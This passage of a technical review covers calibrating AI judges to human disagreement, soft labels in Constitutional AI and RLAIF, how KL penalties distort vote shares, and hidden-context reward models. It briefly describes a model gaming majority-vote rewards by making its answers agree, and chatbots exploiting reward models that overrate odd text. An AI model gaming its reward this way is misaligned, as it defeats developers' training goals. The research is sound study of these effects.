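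The fitted numbers often worked on other RewardBench 2 tasks but usually failed to transfer between those tasks and translation. So a developer would need new labelled items for each kind of task, and possibly for each new prompt.

### Adjusting the judge's activations

A judge's internal calculations contain information that its votes leave out. As a language model processes a text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, keep the model's weights fixed but add a correction to the activations h at one layer:

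h′ = h + αVa(x)

V contains a few directions, usually eight, that are the same for all items. For each item x, a(x) sets how far to move along each direction, and α scales the whole correction. A simple formula computes a(x) from the activations and the judge's original probabilities. The remaining layers then turn h′ into new probabilities for the labels. Training adjusts V and the formula so that these probabilities score well against individual human ratings. Because a(x) depends on the activations too, the method can treat two items differently even when the judge's original probabilities are the same.

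To find out what such corrections could achieve, the researchers first computed them from the human ratings of the test items. Across 14 benchmarks, this reduced the average distance to the human ratings from 0.565 to 0.179. One layer's activations are thus enough to produce roughly the right splits. The hard part is predicting the correction for an item that nobody has rated.

The next table shows how well trained corrections did on new items, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The comparison method is Dirichlet calibration, which mixes and rescales the judge's output probabilities with a fitted formula. It was the best of the methods that change only those probabilities.

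| | Original judge | Output probabilities corrected | Activations corrected | Weights fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over 14 benchmarks | 0.565 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.338 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.371 | 0.214 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| Scruples (moral verdicts on anecdotes) | 0.683 | 0.375 | 0.348 | 0.343 |

Correcting the output probabilities alone achieved 88 percent of the average gain from correcting activations. Correcting activations was slightly but consistently better, with a lower distance on 13 of the 14 benchmarks. Fine-tuning did better than both, but it trained about 10 million parameters, compared with at most 115,000 for the activation method.

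ChaosNLI gives the clearest result because each of its test items has 100 ratings. Most of the other benchmarks have three to eight per item, so even a perfect judge's predictions would differ somewhat from the recorded votes. Training on items with five ratings each still brought the judge closer to the splits among 100 people, which suggests that small groups of raters can supply useful training data.

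Scruples is the closest of these benchmarks to a test of value conflict. The adjusted judge improved greatly on it, but this may be partly because the adjustment spread the votes on every anecdote, as higher temperatures did for emotion labels. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the judge can identify which anecdotes divide people.

With few labels, the choice of method matters little. On DynaSent, a collection of sentences with sentiment labels, Lyu and colleagues measured the error of each judge's probabilities against individual ratings. With 100 training items, the error fell from 0.728 to 0.501 with corrected outputs, 0.505 with corrected activations and 0.510 with fine-tuning. With 1,000 items, the error was 0.491 with corrected outputs, 0.482 with corrected activations and 0.451 with fine-tuning. However, even the 100-item test used far more than 100 labelled items, because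 the experiment kept another 3,707 for choosing settings.

All three methods did much worse when they were fitted to one benchmark and tested on another. On seven benchmarks with five-point scales, the original judge's average error was 1.096.

| Where the human ratings came from | Output probabilities corrected | Activations corrected | Weights fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same benchmark | 0.489 | 0.473 | 0.450 |
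| Another benchmark | 0.732 | 0.850 | 0.786 |

The simplest method transferred best. This may be because it mainly corrects general overconfidence, which occurs in many tasks, while the activation method also learns how particular raters respond to particular texts.

A fitted judge can also reduce the number of people needed for a survey. On two collections of chatbot answers, people rated 10 percent of the items and the judge rated the rest. With its activations corrected, the judge made estimates of overall human ratings as precise as they would have been if people had rated 38 to 39 percent more items. Without this correction, the judge improved the estimates little or made them worse.

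### Predicting known raters

A model can also predict the human split by forecasting each rater's vote. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report on a competition that tested both this approach and direct prediction of the split. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, which covered sarcastic replies, ironic replies in nine languages, question pairs that might be paraphrases, and natural language inference.

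The table shows the distance between predicted and actual splits. The scales differ between datasets, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 |
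| Same split for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

Opt-ICL, the overall winner, fine-tuned a large language model and then put as many of a rater's past labels in the prompt as would fit. The runner-up, which Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also gave a model examples of each rater's past labels. The third system, twinhter, trained a version of BERT, a much smaller model, on text-rater pairs. All three predicted each rater's label and added up the predictions. Opt-ICL's team found that past labels helped greatly but the raters' demographic details made almost no difference, which fits the poor results from demographic personas.

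The gains can be modest, as in the irony scores. With two labels, the distance is twice the error in the predicted share of raters choosing a given label, so Opt-ICL's predictions were off by about 0.21 on average, compared with 0.26 for predicting the same split for every item. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because if 30 percent of people would call a reply ironic, the share among five raters will differ from that figure by 0.17 on average.

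Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition measured how well systems predicted the votes of known people. For paraphrase and inference, the "human split" always came from the same four raters. A system could do well by learning that one of them gives high scores, which wouldn't help it predict how a new group would divide. Leonardelli and colleagues list the lack of unseen raters among the competition's limitations.

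Repeated sampling still had some value. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) found in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* that averaging several sampled predictions, or taking a majority vote among them, improved results on all the tasks they tried. Choosing the best sample, which works well in mathematics, did not. Another team generated 128 explanations for each inference item and measured how much they differed in meaning. It used this spread, along with the text, as input to a fitted model and tied with twinhter for first place on that dataset. Spread that is a poor estimate of the human split can therefore still help predict it, once a model has learned from human labels how the two are related.

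### Whether to ask for a single label

The methods above mostly learn from votes in which each person picks one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question the use of such votes in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. A rater may find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable because the comment lacks context or the instructions define toxicity loosely, but a forced choice hides this. They propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable.

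Suppose raters must choose one label for a comment, and 40 percent choose "toxic" while 60 percent choose "not toxic". If everyone accepts only the label they chose, 40 percent consider "toxic" reasonable. If 30 percent of those who chose "not toxic" would also accept "toxic", 58 percent consider it reasonable (0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60). A moderator who removes comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second. The votes are the same in both cases, so a moderator could not distinguish them using a judge that matched the votes perfectly.

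Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't determine the response sets unless the options cover every combination of labels. Adding a "maybe" option achieves this for a yes-or-no question, as long as raters are told to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

They then tested what happens when a developer chooses a judge by its agreement with forced choices. Across 11 rating tasks and eight models, this method could select a judge that was up to 30 percent worse at reproducing human decisions about what to filter. One reason is that models differ in how they resolve doubtful cases. When rating whether summaries were fluent, some judges that had given the negative label would also have accepted the positive one about 10 percent of the time, and others 53 percent of the time.

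The study had no human response sets, so the researchers simulated them by varying what share of the raters who chose one label would also accept the other. Comparing full vote shares worked almost as well as comparing response sets until that share reached 20 to 30 percent, while comparing majority labels did worse even when the share was low. How much forced choices matter in practice therefore depends on this share, which the study didn't measure in people. A developer could estimate it from a small sample, since about 100 ratings collected in both forms were enough in the simulations to convert the remaining forced choices.

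Forced choices are still the right target for a judge that has to predict a vote, but response sets, which record every label a person accepts, could help explain it. If people divide evenly but nearly all accept both labels, the text or the rule is probably unclear. If each person accepts only one label, they hold firm, opposing views, which may come from different values or different readings of the text.

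### Counting a prediction as human labels

A judge may match people well on average but still be badly wrong about particular items. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, by Ryan Lail, describes a way to estimate where such errors are likely, so that developers can collect more human labels there.

The method treats the judge's predicted split as a batch of human labels and adds the real labels to it. Let q be the predicted shares, λ the number of labels that the prediction is worth, and c the counts from n human votes. The updated estimate is

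(λq + c) / (λ + n)

The judge's prediction matters less as human votes accumulate. Suppose the judge predicts that 80 percent of people will call a comment toxic, and its prediction is given the weight of five human votes. It then counts as four votes for "toxic" and one against. If five people vote and only one chooses "toxic", the totals are 5 for and 5 against, so the new estimate is 50 percent. If 20 people vote instead, in the same proportions, the totals are 8 for and 17 against, and the estimate falls to 32 percent.

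A regression estimates λ for each item from features such as the judge's stated confidence, how much its prediction changes with the wording of the prompt, and how closely the item resembles items people have already labelled. It chooses the feature weights that make the existing human labels most probable, without retraining the judge.

The total evidence, λ + n, makes it possible to separate judge ignorance from rater disagreement. The entropy of the estimated split equals the expected entropy of the true split, which measures rater disagreement, plus the average amount one more human vote would reveal about the true split, which measures judge ignorance. The table applies Lail's formulas to two items with an estimated split of 50–50.

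| | Evidence worth 10 labels | Evidence worth 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total entropy, in bits | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rater disagreement | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Judge ignorance | 0.069 | 0.007 |

Total entropy gives both items the same priority, but another label is far more useful on the item with less evidence, because the even split on the other item is almost certainly real.

### Dice with known odds

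The true split of opinion among people is never known exactly, so Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice. Each die had a known bias and came with a description, and the descriptions ranged from useless to almost fully informative. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, predicted how 100 rolls would fall, and up to ten actual rolls served as the human labels. The entropy of a die's true odds stood in for rater disagreement.

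The method separated the two quantities well. Estimated disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the dice's true entropy and −0.12 with the error that remained. Estimated ignorance had a correlation of 0.66 with the error and only 0.08 with the true entropy. But total entropy also correlated with the error, at 0.57, so the separation improved error detection only moderately. Lail's regression also used how informative each description was, which developers wouldn't normally know for real items.

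The judge's stated confidence was misleading. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the descriptions of the dice were useless, and 15 when they were so informative that the predictions were almost perfect. The judge may have been confident that an unknown die should get even odds. That is a sensible forecast, but confidence in it doesn't indicate how wrong the forecast might be.

### Choosing which items people should label

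On 3,113 ChaosNLI items, the judge was again often wrong despite high stated confidence, which averaged 90.3. Its predicted shares differed from the human shares by 0.458, summed over the three labels, while two groups of 50 people from the same pool differed by 0.158. Across items, the rank correlation with error was only −0.13 for stated confidence and 0.11 for the entropy of the predicted split. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) also warns that a judge's confidence may not fall as the risk of human disagreement rises, and trains a separate estimator for this reason.

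Lail gave each item between zero and ten human labels, then used several rules to choose which 10% of the items should receive more. The table shows how much the new labels reduced the total error on the chosen items.

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
| --- | --- |
| Highest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
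| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing items by entropy was no better than choosing them at random. Sending human reviewers the items with the most divided AI votes may therefore do no more to correct the judge than sending them random items. The divided items may help identify unclear rules, as they did for Nakamura and colleagues, but they aren't necessarily the ones on which the judge is most mistaken.

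The advantage of estimated ignorance over entropy is less certain than it appears from the totals. The 95 percent interval for that advantage ran from 1.7 to 11.9, but Lail compared seven rules, which makes a lucky result more likely. The version planned as the main test ranked items by the expected benefit of one more label. It removed 12.7 units, and its advantage over entropy was not statistically clear.

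Labelling the items with the fewest labels did about as well because the regression valued nearly every prediction at about five labels, so total evidence varied almost entirely with the number of human labels. Estimating λ should help more when a judge predicts votes much better on some kinds of item than on others. Testing that would require a dataset with such differences and many human labels on each item, and Lail knows of no public dataset that has both.

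## Constitutional AI: turning AI vote shares into a reward

Developers also use AI judgments to train other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score the preferred answers higher, and a chatbot then learns to write answers that score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, follows the same steps but takes the comparisons from a judge model. If the judge gives one answer a 0.6 probability of being better, the developer can keep that number as a soft label or round it up to 1. Both the label and the training that follows affect how closely the finished chatbot reflects the 60 to 40 split.

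### How Constitutional AI made its labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) used AI feedback to make a chatbot less harmful without any human labels for harm. A model criticised and revised its own answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the revisions. The second model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

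A feedback model received each conversation, two answers marked (A) and (B), and a written principle for choosing between them. Its probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)", rescaled to add up to 1, became a soft label. Each label therefore comes from the probabilities of a single judgment, with no repeated sampling. The researchers then trained one reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

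Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each label. Most were instructions to choose the less harmful answer, worded slightly differently. Some were meant to discourage preachy answers, and one was to choose the answer that sounded most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. The researchers report that mixing principles made the reward model notably more robust than using a single one, but they give no figures. Because the AI judged each pair of answers under only one principle, we can't tell from the labels which pairs it would have judged differently under another.

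In another version, the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing. The reasoning usually already contained its choice, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 100 percent, and chatbots trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly. Limiting them to between 40 and 60 percent helped more, and the researchers used this range for their main results. They attribute the extreme probabilities to the reasoning, but this version also used a different feedback model, already trained with human feedback to be helpful, and that training may be part of the cause.

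### What the paper checked

Bai and colleagues say, again without figures, that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. They suspect this is due to good calibration, which they tested on comparison questions they had written and ranked themselves. That test measures calibration to a single correct answer, not to raters.

A separate test of whether models can recognise harmful conversations used 254 examples that two people had rated at an extreme of the harmfulness scale. This excluded the conversations most likely to divide people. None of the paper's tests compared a soft label with the share of people who chose each answer.

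Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbots less harmful than chatbots trained on human harm labels. Part of this lead probably comes from a change in instructions. The crowdworkers who compared the chatbots were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the older human labels came from workers without that instruction and tended to reward evasion. The comparison also measures average preference, so a chatbot could win whether or not its training labels matched how people's judgments split.

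### Soft labels in RLAIF

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested AI feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. They had a version of the language model PaLM 2 choose between two answers, numbered 1 and 2, and turned its probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2" into a soft label.

They judged every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the judge's choice often depended on the order. The largest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position both times on 18 percent of summary pairs, and the smallest on 56 percent. As in Wang and colleagues' tests, averaging can make a label look divided when only the order changed the verdict.

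The researchers rounded the labels before comparing them with human choices, so 0.6 and 0.99 counted the same. For summaries, they kept only the comparisons on which the human rater was highly confident. With the best prompt for each task, the rounded labels matched human choices 78.0 percent of the time on summaries, 69.1 percent on helpfulness and 72.1 percent on harmlessness. These figures can't show whether people were more divided on pairs with labels near one half.

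Sampling the judge repeatedly made its labels less accurate. On summaries, a single chain of reasoning at temperature 0 was 78.0 percent accurate, while averaging 16 chains gave 76.2 percent at temperature 0.3 and 72.8 percent at temperature 1. Using four chains instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points, so the quality of the reasoning seems to matter more than the number of samples. Bai and colleagues, however, found a small gain from averaging five chains on their own questions. Both tests measured only how often the judge picked the correct winner, and an average can do this less often while still moving closer to the share of people who preferred each option.

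People preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to the starting model's 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the model trained on human feedback. They had no overall preference between the two trained models. So AI labels can improve average quality even when nobody has checked whether they reflect disagreement among people.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues also tried using the judge's scores directly as rewards. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward was the probability-weighted mean score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Unlike Wang and colleagues' risk-averse mean, this reward does not depend on the spread of the scores.

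### The score difference that fits a soft label

To see what a reward model learns from a soft label, let p be the label for answer A and let d = r_A − r_B be the difference between the two answers' scores. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a probability s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d) of winning, and the training loss for the comparison is

L(d) = −p log s(d) − (1−p) log(1 − s(d))

Its slope is s(d) − p. The loss falls as d grows until the predicted probability reaches p, and rises after that. The best difference therefore satisfies s(d) = p, which gives

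d = log(p / (1−p))

With a hard label of p = 1, the loss has no such minimum. It keeps falling as the difference grows, so only the limits of the model or an early end to training stop the difference from increasing.

The table gives the best difference for three vote shares, with and without the limits that Bai and colleagues tried.

| Vote share for A | No limit | Limit of 80 percent | Limit of 60 percent |
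| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

With a 60 percent limit, a narrow preference and near certainty lead to the same score difference. Written reasoning had already pushed most probabilities close to 0 or 1, so most labels must have become exactly 0.4 or 0.6. These labels show which answer won but almost nothing about how close the decision was.

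The limit may have helped simply by making the reward differences smaller. For a label of 0.99, it cuts the difference by a factor of 11. It also weakens harmlessness relative to helpfulness in the combined reward, because the human labels for helpfulness had no limit. That could explain why the chatbots became less extreme. Both explanations would hold even if the labels contained no information about human disagreement.

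The loss is linear in p, so when a developer mixes principles, only the average label matters for comparisons that the reward model can't tell apart. If half of the principles give A a label of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.3, the best difference is 0.41, the same as if every principle had given 0.6. The reward therefore doesn't show whether the principles conflicted.

### What training does to a 60 percent vote share

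Even a reward model that reproduces the vote share perfectly doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will. The chatbot learns to maximise

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The second term penalizes the chatbot for moving away from the starting model. This discourages it from producing odd text that the reward model overrates. A smaller coefficient β lets the chatbot move further.

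Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Let a be the starting model's probability of giving A, and x the trained model's. The quantity to maximise is then

x·r_A + (1−x)·r_B − β [x log(x/a) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−a))]

Setting the slope to zero gives

x/(1−x) = a/(1−a) · e^(d/β)

This is a case of what physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists were using the same form by 2005, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own. Replacing d with log(p/(1−p)) gives

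x/(1−x) = a/(1−a) · (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

The penalty coefficient β therefore changes the vote share the way sampling temperature changes a judge's probabilities, by raising the odds to the power 1/β.

Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A, that the soft label is exactly 0.6, and that the starting model gives each answer half the time. A label of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of A. With a coefficient of 1, the trained model has the same odds and gives A 60 percent of the time. With a coefficient of 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the trained model gives A 98 percent of the time.

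| Coefficient β | Final share of A, starting from 50 percent | Final share of A, starting from 10 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55.1% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 14.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The label was perfectly calibrated in every row, so calibrated labels are not enough to preserve a human split. The last column shows that a coefficient of 1 preserves the split only if the starting model has no preference. If the starting model gives A 10 percent of the time, training with that coefficient raises A's share to only 14 percent.

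Limiting labels to 60 percent doesn't solve the problem, because a 60 percent label produced the 98 percent. With a coefficient of 1, the limit would cause the opposite error by turning a 99 percent consensus into a 60 to 40 split.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that training can distort preferences even when the reward model represents them perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse. Without any penalty, a 51 to 49 preference is enough to make the model give only the majority answer.

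Published coefficients tend to be well below 1. Lee, Phatale and colleagues used 0.05, and *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) used 0.2. Constitutional AI reused the settings of an earlier Anthropic project, whose coefficient was 0.001 according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Raising the coefficient can make a chatbot worse. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's models got the best human ratings with coefficients of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings with 0 or 2.

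These numbers are only roughly comparable with the example, which assumes the rewards are differences in log odds. Developers may scale their rewards differently, and they usually stop training before the chatbot reaches the optimum. The formula shows which way training pushes the chatbot, but a real chatbot may give the minority answer more often than the table suggests.

### Changing the objective

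Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus equal to the entropy of the chatbot's answers. The training objective is then highest when the chatbot gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward. With two answers, these probabilities equal the vote shares, regardless of the starting model's probabilities.

This is harder with real text, because a bonus for variety also rewards nonsense. Xiao and colleagues applied the bonus only to responses that resemble natural language. For Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence between the chatbot's answers and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 with standard training to 1.57 with the restricted bonus. For the smaller OPT-1.3B, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. These figures measure how well the chatbot matches the reward model, so they show a match with people only if the reward model itself matches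 people.

With the entropy bonus, the probability of a view also depends on how many ways there are to word it. Suppose the majority view has ten equally good wordings and the minority view has one. If people prefer each majority wording to the minority one by 60 to 40, the majority view will get 15 times the probability of the minority view, or about 94 percent of the total.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability the model already gives it, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. If two outcomes had rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the model would end up producing them 60% and 40% of the time. Arabi and colleagues' reward for simulated coin flips had the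 same aim.

For chatbots as for judges, keeping the proportions makes sense only when the minority answer is reasonable.

### Rubric scores and majority votes as rewards

More recent training often uses AI judgments without turning them into pairwise labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, describes a move towards rubrics, which are written criteria that a judge uses to score answers. Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible on tasks where no program can check the answer.

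Rubric scores usually aren't log odds, and neither are raw vote shares, so a coefficient of 1 no longer preserves the split. Suppose a developer uses vote shares as rewards, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If the chatbot initially gives A and B equally often, a coefficient of 0.1 would make it give A 88 percent of the time, and a coefficient of 1 would make it give A 55 percent of the time. Keeping the split at 60 to 40 would require a coefficient of about 0.49, and other splits would require different coefficients.

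Majority-vote rewards discard even more information. In one kind of training without an answer key, a model solves the same problem several times, and each solution earns a reward if its final answer matches the most common one. The model can then increase its reward just by making its answers agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes leaving the final answer out of both the reward update and the KL penalty, so that the model can learn only by changing its reasoning. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, making the reasoning equally repetitive would incur a penalty that grows with the length of the reasoning. The method is meant to prevent the model from gaining reward through agreement alone, but it still rewards the majority answer. That may suit mathematics, where one answer is right, but on a question of taste it would train the model to stop giving the minority view.

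### Estimating average ratings

Calibrated probabilities are more clearly useful for measuring human preferences than for training models. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used AI judges to estimate how chatbots would rank on LMArena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison.

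Eight judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 chatbots on six criteria, with the answers shown in both orders. The usual method converts each score difference into a win, tie or loss. The resulting ratings put the chatbots in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but were off by 45.9 points on average because the gaps between strong and weak chatbots were too wide.

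Their alternative, Soft-Elo, converts the score difference s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−ks). They fitted k to human votes, leaving out every comparison that involved the chatbot they were rating. The average error fell to 17.9 points, while the order of the chatbots hardly changed.

Hard labels exaggerate the gaps between chatbots. Suppose 60 percent of users would prefer chatbot A's answer on every prompt, and a judge always notices this slight advantage. A would win every comparison under hard labels, making its lead far too large, whereas labels of 0.6 would give it the correct lead of about 70 Elo points.

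Kargi and Salinas also compared ways of combining the eight judges, using 18,158 pairs that all of them had scored.

| Method | Average error, in Elo points |
| --- | --- |
| One judge, hard labels | 47.6 |
| Eight judges, most common label | 56.0 |
| Eight judges, vote share | 43.7 |
| One judge, calibrated probabilities | 18.5 |
| Eight judges, average of calibrated probabilities | 15.9 |

The vote share of eight judges was only slightly better than one judge's hard labels and much worse than one judge's calibrated probabilities. Kohli's result about correlated panels suggests this is because judges who tend to agree produce vote shares close to 0 or 1 even where users are divided.

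But most of the improvement may come from making the labels less extreme. When Kargi and Salinas gave every winner the same label of 0.75, the average error was 17.5 points, compared with 17.8 for Soft-Elo in the same test. They chose 0.75 by checking which constant worked best on the final results, which a developer rating a new chatbot couldn't do. Still, a constant label doesn't show which pairs are close, much like the labels of 0.4 and 0.6 in Constitutional AI.

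Calibration can also make a poor judge look better. On a collection of French comparisons, Soft-Elo reduced the rating error for both Qwen judges but made their rankings worse. For Qwen3-32B, the error fell from 62.4 to 49.7 points while the rank correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.58. This judge's score differences were weak predictors of which answer people preferred, so the fitted probabilities moved towards one half, which brought all the ratings closer together.

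Each LMArena comparison has only one human vote, so the data again can't distinguish divided users from an unsure judge. The difference hardly matters for a rating averaged over thousands of comparisons, because both cases lead to the same expected number of wins.

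## Raters with different aims: what a single average reward hides

A 60 to 40 vote can hide a large difference in how much the two sides stand to gain. Suppose a chatbot can give answer X or answer Y. Sixty percent of raters would get 1 unit more benefit from X than from Y, and 40 percent would get 10 units more from Y than from X. If all raters vote for the answer that benefits them more, X wins 60 to 40. But Y gives raters 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units more benefit on average.

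If the 40 percent would gain only 1 unit from Y, the vote would still be 60 to 40, but X would be better on average by 0.2 units. If they would gain 1.5 units, the two answers would be equally good on average. A judge whose vote shares match people's exactly would give 0.6 in all three cases, and a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on that label would give X the same lead of 0.41. More votes or better calibration can't show which answer is better on average, because a vote records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

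### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a problem of hidden context, meaning any information that affects raters' feedback but is not given to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its users' votes. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but very costly for the few who need the money. The hidden context here is family income, but it could also be the instructions a rater followed or a lapse of attention.

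A reward model that gives each answer one score has to combine these different points of view. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by Borda count. In elections, this rule gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below that candidate. For chatbot answers, it amounts to the average share of votes an answer wins against the others.

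The result follows from how training sets the scores. With unlimited votes and every pair compared equally often, the loss is lowest when each answer a satisfies

Σ s(r_a − r_c) = Σ p(a, c)

Both sums run over all the other answers c. On the left, s is the logistic function, so the sum adds up the model's predicted win rates for a. On the right, p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the answers by their actual average win rates.

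That order can differ from the order by average benefit even when most raters prefer the more beneficial answer in every pair. The next table uses an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof. The 10 percent of raters who get only 1 unit from B also get nothing from A.

| Answer | Benefit to raters | Average benefit | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 for 60 percent, 0 for 40 percent | 6.0 | 60% |
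| B | 3 for 90 percent, 1 for 10 percent | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40 and has by far the highest average benefit. But B beats C by 90 to 10, which lifts B's average win rate above A's, so the reward model scores B highest. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers the raters saw.

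Raters can also benefit from lying. If the 60 percent who like A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35 percent and A would come first.

The Borda ranking agrees with average benefit when hidden context affects every answer in the same way. Each answer has a gap between its benefit to a random rater and its average benefit. The two rankings match if these gaps are independent of one another and have the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Careless slips might roughly meet these conditions. Conflicting aims usually won't, because some answers divide people much more than others. In the table, A's benefit varies by 10 units between raters, while C's doesn't vary at all.

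Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other method of learning from such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average benefit. Their proof uses two populations that vote identically but have opposite rankings by average benefit, like the two versions of the 60 to 40 example.

### Predicting a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' partial remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. One version, like Zhang and colleagues' later mean-and-variance model, gives each answer a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is then

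Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. It adds up the probability of every combination in which A scores higher, and counts ties as half. Both versions learn from single votes, by making the recorded winners as probable as possible.

Single votes can reveal a wide spread in an answer's scores because a divisive answer sometimes beats answers with much higher averages. Suppose an answer's average score is 2 units below a rival's, and the rival's scores have a standard deviation of 1. The answer would win 8 percent of votes if its standard deviation were also 1, but 35 percent if it were 5. Both versions treat the scores of two answers as independent, so they can't show that the people who like one answer are the same people who dislike the other.

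To test the method, Siththaranjan and colleagues used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. The prompts revealed which instruction applied, since most of the harmlessness prompts were written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instruction, which made the instruction a hidden context that no model could predict from the prompt.

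They trained reward models on this data and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe answer with a harmful one. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer |
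| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The low quantile is the score that an answer is predicted to exceed 99 percent of the time. Harmful answers to jailbreaks tend to please raters who want help and displease raters who want safety, so their predicted scores are widely spread and their low quantile is poor. With ten scores, ranking answers by the low quantile roughly halved the ordinary model's rate of preferring harmful answers, but lowered helpfulness by 2 percentage points. Predicting a distribution didn't help on its own, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one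 when the researchers ranked answers by mean score.

The models' predicted scores also revealed that the labels came from two instructions. In the bell-curve version, differences between answers explained 89 percent of the variation in predicted scores on the helpfulness data and 77 percent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent on the combined data.

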